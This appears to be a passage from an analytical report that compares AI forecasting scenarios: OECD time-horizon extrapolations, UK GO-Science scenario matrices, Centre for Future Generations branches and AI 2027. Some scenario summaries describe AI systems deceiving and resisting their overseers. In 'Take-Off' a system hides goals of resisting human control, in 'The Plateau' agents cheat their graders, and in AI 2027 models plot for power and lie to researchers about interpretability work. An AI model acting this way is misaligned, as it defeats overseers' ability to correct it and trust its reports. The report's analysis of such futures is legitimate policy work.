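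| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | DNA sequencing costs |

In the stalled scenario, 137 minutes doubles once to 274 minutes, or four hours and 34 minutes, which the paper rounds down to four hours. At a steady pace, it doubles eight times to 35,072 minutes (137 × 2⁸), or about 24 days.

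If each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or 43 in total. The fifth would take another 20 months and be almost two-thirds complete by June 2030, giving about 4.6 doublings and a horizon of roughly 57 hours. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon passes one month in early 2029. Hobbs and colleagues end the projection at one month because they think the measure is not very informative about longer tasks.

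These figures are correct only if a day means 24 hours of work. The 24 days are 585 hours of human work, which would take someone on a 40-hour week more than three months. The "2 days" in the slow scenario would take that person well over a week. A minister who reads the figures as ordinary working days will underestimate how much work these scenarios describe.

Past technologies have followed all four shapes. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound and made faster travel impractical. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, when researchers had exhausted the easy finds from existing methods. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 as new methods replaced old ones. These cases are not evidence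 about which shape AI will follow, but the aircraft case raises the useful question of whether anything limits AI progress as drag limited aircraft speed.

### Why steady speeding-up reaches infinity

In the accelerating scenario, the doublings take 7 months, then 7 × 0.9, then 7 × 0.9² and so on. This is a geometric series, and the time needed for n doublings is:

T(n) = 7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

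As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 70 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the 70 months after October 2025, and the horizon becomes infinite in August 2031. By June 2030 it has doubled fifteen times, to more than eight years of non-stop human work, and all the remaining doublings happen in the next 14 months.

More generally, if each doubling takes a fraction r less time than the last, the infinite point comes after 7/r months. That is 233 months (2045) at 3% and 23 months (September 2027) at 30%. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% "relatively arbitrary", yet raising r from 3% to 30% brings the date forward by more than 17 years.

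They give different dates for when AI would reach the abilities described in the accelerating scenario: 2027 at 30%, 2034 at 3% and 2037 with no speeding-up. These abilities are finite, so most of the dates come before the infinite point. They do not state the corresponding task length, but all three dates fit about twenty doublings, a millionfold increase.

No real system will have an infinite horizon, so the curve must stop describing AI before it reaches one. It is also very hard to measure r early enough to be useful. METR's best estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161. A 3% change would be about four days, too small to detect in data this noisy.

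The initial doubling time matters as much as the bend. If the software horizon grows steadily from 137 minutes, it reaches a month in August 2030 with a doubling time of seven months, in autumn 2028 with METR's 131 days, and in autumn 2027 with the 89 days measured since 2024. A team could therefore produce anything from a slow scenario to a fast one just by choosing which years to fit.

### Checking the plateau against later models

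The OECD paper came out on 3 February 2026, but its evidence ends in October 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 320 minutes for the model, already longer than the four hours that the paper's stalled scenario gives for 2030.

Opus 4.5 also exceeded the 274-minute plateau on the old tasks, scoring 289 minutes, so the change of test suite does not explain the result. But the measurement is imprecise, with a confidence interval on the new tasks of 170 to 729 minutes. METR also corrected a statistical error in March 2026, and a downward correction of 15% would bring the 320-minute estimate below the plateau.

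Opus 4.5 had not passed the plateau at the stricter 80% success rate either. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a post that reproduces METR's announcement, gives an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The stalled scenario would put the plateau at 52 minutes, double GPT-5's 26.

By May 2026 these doubts mattered much less, because the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours was more than three times that plateau. The horizon had grown from 26 minutes to 3.1 hours in nine months, which is nearly three doublings, while even the accelerating scenario allows for little more than one. If the new tasks raised GPT-5's 80% figure by 55%, as they did its 50% figure, the growth would still be more than two doublings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that her software forecasts, which drew partly on the trend, felt much too conservative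 a month after she made them.

The OECD paper gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, which is probably a misreading of METR's figure of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The paper uses 137 minutes as its base, so GPT-5 was most likely the base, not a model that had already exceeded it. The 217-minute figure is therefore probably not evidence against the plateau.

The later measurements show that the stalled scenario set its plateau too low, but they don't rule out a stall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. A planner can keep the scenario by raising the plateau, without changing the account of how progress stops.

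### What the software trend leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of their tests. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

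In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to argue that systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon, the length of task its systems complete 80% of the time, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Five months is a short period, and the tasks that staff choose to hand over may affect the result. Still, Naam's data are more relevant to a finance or labour ministry that wants to know what AI can do at work, while the benchmark is better suited to comparing successive models.

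Software is also only one of seven kinds of task that Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated:

| Task | Longest at 50% success (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Mid-2030 if progress stalls | Mid-2030 if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert science questions | 741 | 2.5 | 1 day | 1 month |
| Difficult maths problems | 119 | 2.9 | 3 hours | Over 1 month |
| Software | 137 | 7 | 4 hours | 24 days |
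| Driving without human help | 93 | 20 | 3 hours | 1 day |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 | 5 | 4 minutes | 14 days |
| Using a computer | 1.8 | 4 | 3 minutes | Over 1 month |
| Moving a simulated robot arm | 1.8 | 6 | 3 minutes | 2 days |

The last column shows how fragile long extrapolations are. General computer use rises more than 24,000-fold, from under two minutes to more than a month, and overtakes software. That result depends on a short doubling time and much less data than the software trend has. Driving on real roads improves far more slowly than anything else in the table.

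### Nine abilities on a five-point scale

The scenarios also use the OECD's capability indicators, because a school inspector or a care-home manager cannot infer from a longer horizon which human abilities AI will match. The indicators rate the best AI systems on nine abilities, and a score of 5 means roughly human level. Each ability has several parts. Metacognition, for instance, includes judging whether a strategy is working and knowing how confident to be.

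| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if it slows | 2030 if it continues | 2030 if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
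| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The 2030 scores are hypothetical. The team chose them by judging the evidence, because no formula converts a 24-day software horizon into a 4 for creativity. They should therefore carry less weight than their neat layout suggests.

The OECD's expert group had warned that systems at the same general level might combine very different abilities, with very different effects. Hobbs and colleagues responded with two variants of each scenario, which are mainly useful for showing that AI could improve unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but systems cannot durably learn anything new after training, which also holds back their social skills and problem solving. In "Digital-only AI", systems do well at computer tasks while robots stay at their 2024 level. A hospital would face quite different staffing decisions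 under these two variants, although both belong to the same broad scenario.

The interviewed experts mostly expected something between slower and continued progress by 2030. Some also thought AI could plausibly surpass people at most tasks by then, while others doubted it would do so even over decades.

### Limits on computing power, electricity and data

Trends in AI's inputs help planners judge how long a trend in capability can last. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. Hardware has become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the cost of that computing power rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Five more years at that rate would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to about $17 billion, so developers could run out of money before they run out of any physical resource.

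Hobbs and colleagues rely on estimates suggesting that developers could physically keep up the pace until about 2030, when a training run could use 10,000 times the computing power that went into GPT-4. Electricity would probably be the first constraint. A run of that size might need 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all data centres in the United States at the time of the estimate. Developers could spread the work over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, to avoid overloading one local grid. Chip production could become a limit around the same time or slightly later.

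Data may also run short, since the amount of new text on the web is growing more slowly than the amount developers use. Developers can also train on video and audio, or have models generate problems and check the answers. Generated problems work best where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics and code. A data shortage could therefore slow progress in social or creative work while time horizons on software tasks kept rising.

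Growth in the computing power used to train models to reason faces a nearer limit. Developers had been increasing it about tenfold a year, from a low starting point. Once it takes up most of the total available for training, it can grow only as fast as that total. The paper predicts that this will happen in 2026. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, makes a similar argument about the fast doubling since 2024 and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If so, a team that extends the 89-day trend to 2030 is assuming that a temporary period of catch-up growth will continue.

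Progress could continue after one of these limits is reached. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in computing power each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual computing power, this gives an effective increase of about elevenfold a year. If the horizon depends on this combined figure and computing power stops growing, algorithms alone would supply a little over 40% of the previous growth on a logarithmic scale. The horizon's doubling time would then lengthen from seven months to about 16, bending the curve towards the slow scenario rather than the stalled one.

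This rough calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Researchers disagree about whether they would, because some of the most important recent ideas help little except in very large models.

### AI's contribution to its own development

The accelerating scenario depends partly on AI helping to build better AI. When the OECD team wrote, trials had produced conflicting results on whether coding assistants sped developers up or slowed them down. One set found that developers completed tasks 26% faster with AI. Another found that experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with it in their own areas of expertise, although they believed it had sped them up.

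Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's study of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion.

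In the OECD's accelerating scenario, the pace of progress takes 35 months to double. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace doubled in about a year, and the scenario's 10% speed-up per doubling looks too cautious for the near term. But METR's figure comes from easy-to-verify benchmarks, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

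## Combining uncertainties into a set of scenarios

The OECD's four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. But equally capable systems could have very different effects, depending on who controls them, how safe they are and how much people rely on them. Morphological analysis is a way to combine several such uncertainties. A team lists the possible outcomes of each uncertainty, forms every combination, removes the inconsistent ones and develops a few of the rest into scenarios. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method in 2023 and published enough detail for others to follow the main steps.

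### From 27 uncertainties to 32 combinations

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) gives the full account of the exercise that fed into the Bletchley Park summit. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government eventually took part. The team first listed 27 factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how well people would understand the inner workings of models and how far countries would rely on global supply chains. They grouped these factors into five critical uncertainties and gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030:

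| Critical uncertainty | Low outcome | High outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems respond to requests under human oversight | Early AGI that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Access | Large companies control most systems; chips, data and algorithms are scarce | Many start-ups and open-source developers; these inputs are plentiful |
| Safety | Safety work lags behind development, but people put AI into critical systems anyway | Safety work keeps pace, and people can interpret how models work |
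| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life, and the public is wary of it | AI is part of many daily activities, and the public is more positive |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources, and conflict disrupts supply chains | Countries share resources and align their regulations |

Each combination takes one of two outcomes from each of the five rows, so there are 2⁵, or 32, combinations. GO-Science calls limiting each row to two outcomes unrealistic but says it was necessary to get a manageable set, and the team restored the detail afterwards. A harder problem is that each outcome combines several things. For instance, large companies could keep controlling the best systems even if chips became plentiful, but none of the 32 combinations describes that world.

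The team left some developments out of the table because it thought they were fairly certain. In every scenario, frontier models keep improving for a few years, a few companies stay at or near the front, AI worsens existing harms such as disinformation, and more online services come to depend on machine learning. Wack had separated uncertainties from predetermined elements in much the same way. Leaving these developments out also limited the number of combinations, which a sixth row would have doubled to 64.

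### Striking out what cannot hold together

The team next checked each outcome against every outcome in the other rows. The five rows form ten pairs, each with four pairings of outcomes, so there were 40 pairings to judge. The experts could almost as easily have read all 32 combinations. Checking pairs saves far more work on larger problems: six uncertainties with five outcomes each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairings.

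An invented example shows how quickly the list shrinks. Suppose the experts decide that early AGI and low use cannot go together, because firms would rush to adopt anything so capable. The other three uncertainties can still take either outcome, so this removes 2³ = 8 of the 32 combinations and leaves 24. Suppose the experts also rule out open access together with high safety. Eight of the original combinations include that pair, but two of them have already been removed, so this removes six more and leaves 18. Multiplication gives the same answer. Three of the four pairings of capability and use remain, as do three of the four pairings of access and safety, and global cooperation keeps both outcomes, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

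Ruling out four pairs of outcomes can reduce 32 combinations to 13, if each pair shares an outcome with the next. A single mistaken exclusion can therefore remove a useful scenario. The hypothetical rule against combining early AGI with low use, for example, would have removed "Unpredictable Advanced AI", one of the five scenarios the team eventually chose.

GO-Science's checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop, rather than the five most likely.

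### The five scenarios of 2023

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source agents behave unpredictably and cause serious accidents, and terrorists try to use them for biological weapons. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", technology firms control narrow systems that set off a backlash over lost jobs. In "AI 'Wild West'", many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with the number of them. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", very general systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may be too versatile for anyone to evaluate in all its uses. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than many expected and investors look for other opportunities.

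The team scored the finished scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both scenarios with open access are unsafe, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5 for safety. A department that wanted to test a policy in a world with safe open-source systems therefore had no scenario to use. Readers could also conclude that the exercise had found open access to be dangerous, when the team had only chosen to combine open access with low safety.

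The scores also leave out dangerous systems controlled by a few companies, though the stories partly cover them. "Knife's Edge" has a 4 for safety even though nobody in the scenario can fully evaluate its leading system. In 2026 GO-Science lowered the safety score to 1 in the scenario's successor, partly to match the story better.

### The 2026 set

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set after large changes in AI and geopolitics. It keeps the five uncertainties, with some changes to their names and content, and adds a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption. The separation is sensible because a hospital where every doctor uses AI may employ as many doctors as before. The report also moves shortages of chips and data from access to capability, which removes some of the bundling in the earlier table.

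Six uncertainties with five levels each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles. The team wrote five:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

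In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code and does well-defined office work as well as a competent assistant, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended tasks. In "Slow Burn", organisations restrict what AI may do on its own, defences against cyberattacks generally keep up, and job losses are mostly limited to junior staff in a few sectors. In "Open Frontier", anyone can download models nearly as good as the best private ones. Small businesses adapt them cheaply, Chinese systems become the standard in most regions outside the United States and Europe, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

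"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" share a higher level of capability, at which AI matches an average person on most mental tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month or more. In "Augmented Growth", law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most decisions, and many new jobs appear. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies hold almost the whole market, most firms automate many of the jobs people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones.

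AI advances further in "Take-Off", where systems help to develop their own successors and, from 2029, the leading ones outperform experts at virtually every mental task. The most advanced one acquired hidden goals during training, including resisting human control, and by 2030 it runs critical systems. Officials dismiss warnings because the United States and China are racing each other.

This last profile shows the risk of applying consistency rules too strictly. In an annex on how the uncertainties affect one another, GO-Science reasons that people will give insecure systems less autonomy, so these systems will displace fewer workers. Yet "Take-Off" combines the lowest score for security with the highest for displacement. The combination is believable because, in the story, the system hides its aims and competition discourages anyone from looking too closely. A team that had ruled out low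 security with high displacement would have lost its most alarming scenario. Most links between uncertainties are only tendencies, so a team can usefully ask what could bring about an unlikely pairing before ruling it out.

### How the second set was chosen, and how to read its scores

For 2026, GO-Science says only that it used the same methodology, along with research and expert judgement. It describes a shortlist of 13 and a vote for 2023, but reports neither for 2026. Four of the five scenarios are revisions of earlier ones. The team merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off" because the two overlapped, and added "Augmented Growth" to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. These editorial decisions are reasonable, but they are not a new search through the 15,625 profiles.

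The narrative gives "Slow Burn" an access score of 3, but the annex comparing the old and new sets shows the score rising from 1 to 2. The 3 seems the better figure to use, since the story describes affordable systems and a smaller gap between open and closed models. The one-point difference matters little to someone reading the story, but it could matter to an analyst who puts the scores into a spreadsheet.

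Scores from the two editions are not comparable either. In the 2026 edition, a capability score of 1 means the lowest level the team considered plausible by 2030, which is still well above the level of 2026 systems. According to the annex, the capability score of the "Wild West" scenario fell from 3 to 1 when it became "Open Frontier", but the systems in the story probably improved. They were "moderately capable" in the earlier scenario, and in the later one they outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity.

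### The two-axis matrix

Many teams use a simpler method, in which they make the two most important uncertainties the axes of a two-by-two matrix and write a scenario for each quadrant. Wack's first scenarios for France combined the supply of natural gas with the rules of the oil market in this way. People can remember four scenarios without a table of scores. The matrix also makes omissions visible, so a team that leaves a quadrant empty because it dislikes the scenario has to explain why.

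The drawback of using two axes is that everything else must either follow from them or be left out. On a plot of the 2026 scenarios by capability and security alone, "Augmented Growth" would sit at 3 and 5 and "Transformation Economy" at 3 and 4, almost in the same place. Yet unemployment stays stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other. A labour ministry would want to distinguish the two, so it would have to choose different axes and would then lose some other contrast.

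A team can also use the matrix to map scenarios it has built in another way. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They say that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. That imprecision is acceptable in a map, but it would make the matrix a poor starting point for generating scenarios.

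### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank where Özcan and Juijn work, built those five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash because it causes other factors on the list, and job losses because they are largely a consequence of other factors. The team then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, there is a "clear front-runner" if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Definitions like this are easier to check against events than a score of 3 for access.

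Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations describes four of the rules it used to exclude combinations, which together would leave 210. One rule excludes combinations in which the United States and China are in an arms race but AI cannot automate AI research, because the team thought that neither government would make AI such a high priority without that automation.

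Another exclusion concerns powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. The team left out the case in which nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did not consider it unlikely, but they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted fewer scenarios. (The published rule actually strikes out open models with inadequate safeguards, which is presumably a slip, because the team went on to write about that very case.)

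Another rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. Read literally, it also excludes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, because the team defines a narrow lead as less than a year, and an American developer that had fallen behind would also meet that definition. Many governments would want to consider that future, but a single, seemingly logical line in a table can remove it without anyone noticing.

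The team grouped the remaining combinations into ten main narratives and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. The result was five scenarios, each with alternative endings:

- In "The Plateau", developers run short of good data and AI agents learn to cheat the software that grades them. One company gambles on a huge training run in 2027. If it fails, investment collapses but cheap, useful AI spreads widely. If it succeeds, a rival's open-weight model soon catches up, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.
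- In "Big AI", a few American companies dominate because they control the chips, cloud services and customers. AI agents then either drive economic growth at the expense of workers, or give the companies so much power that governments cannot challenge them.
- In "Diplomacy", a serious AI incident slows development. Carefully licensed progress follows in one ending and an unstable pause in the other.
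- In "Arms Race", the American and Chinese governments back rival programmes. One ending includes an invasion of Taiwan.
- In "Take-off", AI speeds up its own development, and in one ending people lose control of it.

Scenarios that branch like this show readers which event separates one future from another, and therefore when a decision might still matter. In "The Plateau", for instance, the branch depends on a single training run. But any error in the shared opening affects both endings. In "The Plateau", progress has already levelled off by late 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's measurements from that spring.

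The experts' comments improved the set in at least one case. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers pointed out that the two sides might instead settle into a long, wary rivalry, so the team wrote both endings.

### Leaving out government action

GO-Science left new British policies out of the 2023 scenarios. If one of them had already contained a licensing scheme for AI developers, an official could not have used it to find out what would happen without one. The omission makes the scenarios less realistic, and GO-Science itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

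British intervention is also hard to exclude consistently. The 2026 set again leaves it out, yet in "Augmented Growth" allies including the EU and the Five Eyes have agreed shared safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so its government must have acted. An official using this scenario to test a proposal for international standards would find that the standards already existed.

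One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions reach a binding safety agreement. This lets readers compare futures with and without a treaty, which is useful when the audience includes many governments and none could bring one about alone. For a single ministry testing its own powers, GO-Science's approach is better, if someone checks each story for policies included by mistake.

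GO-Science left out benign futures in 2023, when most of its experts thought that good outcomes would require policy. It has since included a similar future, "Augmented Growth", which has the top score for both security and cooperation. Including it seems right, since a plan can fail in good times too. For example, a government might spend heavily on retraining people whose jobs turn out to be safe.

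### How many scenarios, and what the rest would have added

The method does not fix the number of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations expected readers to manage about ten at most. If every pairing of outcomes from different axes were possible, a team would need six scenarios to show each pairing at least once on five two-outcome axes, and six would also be enough for ten axes. A small set can therefore cover many pairings if the team chooses the scenarios for coverage.

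Reducing 15,625 profiles to five is less drastic than it sounds, because most of them differ from their neighbours by only a point or two, too little to matter for policy. Losing a whole type of future is more serious. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if access, law or slow-moving organisations held it back. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected roughly this for the United States, with quite rapid progress in AI but little extra growth by 2030. Since informed people consider such a future likely, the set should surely include it.

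The top level of capability appears only in "Take-Off", together with hidden goals, mass unemployment and an arms race. If an official's plan fails in that scenario, the official cannot tell which of these caused the failure. GO-Science handled the lower levels better by writing two scenarios for each, which shows how equally capable AI can lead to different results. A second scenario at the top level, in which people keep control of the systems but still lose their jobs, would have been useful.

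### Do the scenarios reflect the panel's tastes?

The choice of scenarios depends partly on who makes it. The experts in 2023 voted partly on how interesting the combinations were, and the Centre for Future Generations admits that people judge plausibility and relevance differently. GO-Science says its team worked quickly to be ready for the summit and may have missed some perspectives. It commissioned research on public views of the scenarios only after choosing the five.

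The OECD, GO-Science and the Centre all have a future in which progress slows and another in which it accelerates sharply. This agreement could be used to defend the scenarios, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the teams were not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who led the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre's work and advised on or reviewed GO-Science's 2026 set. So did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, were among the Centre's 20 experts. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field.

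Choosing different experts would change the bias without removing it. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry to avoid commercial influence, while GO-Science consulted Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. People inside the companies know things that outsiders do not, but they have an interest in how governments see their products. People who use the scenarios then add their own preferences. For example, the Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three 2026 scenarios with the more capable AI.

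The panel's tastes matter less when officials use the scenarios to look for weaknesses in a plan. A plan that fails in "Open Frontier" has a weakness worth knowing about, whatever the team's reasons for writing that scenario. An official who thinks a future is missing can also use the published scales to write a scenario for it.

This criticism is much stronger against conclusions based on what the scenarios have in common. GO-Science reported in 2023 that a "consistent theme" was that problems are much harder to manage without global measures. It listed stronger international collaboration among its low-regret policies, meaning those unlikely to be a mistake in any of the scenarios. This may well be good advice, but none of the five scenarios scored above 3 for global cooperation, so comparing them could not show how much a more cooperative world would help.

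## Writing one detailed story, as AI 2027 did

GO-Science decided what 2030 would look like in each of its scenarios and then wrote the events leading up to it. A writer can also start from the present, decide what will probably happen in the next year, and treat that as settled when writing the year after. This produces one dated story in which every step has to follow from the one before.

Daniel Kokotajlo tried this in August 2021, when he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis and carried on to 2026. If the probability of each year's events depends on the years before, the probability of the whole story is:

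P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 given 2022) × … × P(2026 given 2022–2025)

Kokotajlo argued that most authors choose the ending first and arrange events to reach it. Working forwards makes gaps harder to hide. He kept asking himself what would really happen next, and at several points he kept a step he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He also came across questions that nobody had asked him, such as what chatbots would say about their own feelings once millions of people a day were asking. The drawback is that readers get only one path, and he expected real events to diverge from it quickly.

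### How the 2021 story fared

It stayed closer to the path than he expected. In Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Kokotajlo went through the story year by year. The main claims came out as follows:

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies tune language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | 2022 | Right |
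| Excitement soars, and training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars | 2023 | Broadly right; costs passed $100 million |
| The United States and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | Right, but the controls began in 2022 |
| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | 2024 | Wrong; developers trained some |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
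| AI propaganda splits the internet into ideological territories | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Happened in 2022, with some help from anonymity |
| Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Broadly right |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right, in both speakers' view |
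| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Too low; Kokotajlo puts it in the billions |

The prediction about longer running times is the most impressive, because in 2021 the usual way to improve a language model was to make it bigger. Kokotajlo says he simply asked what the obvious next use of existing technology was, and that he was lucky with the exact years. He thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he points out that people who run bot networks don't publish their results.

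*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside count by Jonny Spicer, is less favorable than the table. It grades 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 as 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 completely wrong. (The post's totals row has 8 and 6 for the last two categories, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share of completely correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Five of the 7 completely wrong claims were about 2024. One would expect accuracy to fall when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

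Even so, 19 out of 35 is a good result for claims this specific, made before ChatGPT existed. But people still read the 2021 story because it did well, and they have forgotten most of the ones that did badly. The published story also left out Kokotajlo's boldest prediction. He later explained that his unfinished chapter on 2027 had AI taking over the world, with a complete technological transformation between 2027 and 2029. Success in predicting chatbots and assistants is only weak evidence for that prediction.

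### The team and the models behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, using the same method with more people and far more numbers. Kokotajlo led the project, Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, and Thomas Larsen joined full-time that summer. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander spent much less time on it than the others but rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

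The story has five supporting forecasts, which cover computing power, security, the goals AI systems might acquire, when AI will automate coding (the "timelines" forecast) and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence (the "takeoff" forecast). The team defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

The story in AI 2027 was only partly based on its forecasting models. In *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the forecasts of computing power and AI goals went more or less straight into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, and moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text, so they mainly explain the authors' reasoning. The year 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the writing began, but his median had moved later by publication.

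Lifland says the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A realistic story needs some unlikely events, although critics can then object to each of them. Suppose that each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. An author who always chose the most likely outcome for each month would write two years without one, but the chance of at least one in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few unlikely events.

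### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. In 2025, OpenBrain's AI agents are impressive but unreliable. The company concentrates on systems that can help with AI research, because faster research gives it an advantage over its competitors and China. By early 2026, researchers using these systems make progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as they would without them.

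In early 2027 the company's AI systems do nearly all of its coding. China, which is well behind, steals the leading model and narrows the gap. After that, each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next, and within about a year AI progresses from automating coding to automating research and then to superintelligence.

The systems' goals drift from what their makers intended. Earlier models sometimes lied, but later ones plot to gain power and want their successors to share their own goals instead of human ones. Researchers discover that an AI has been lying to them about interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), probably because that research would expose it. The news leaks, and with China only a few months behind, a committee of company and government officials has to vote on whether to slow down.

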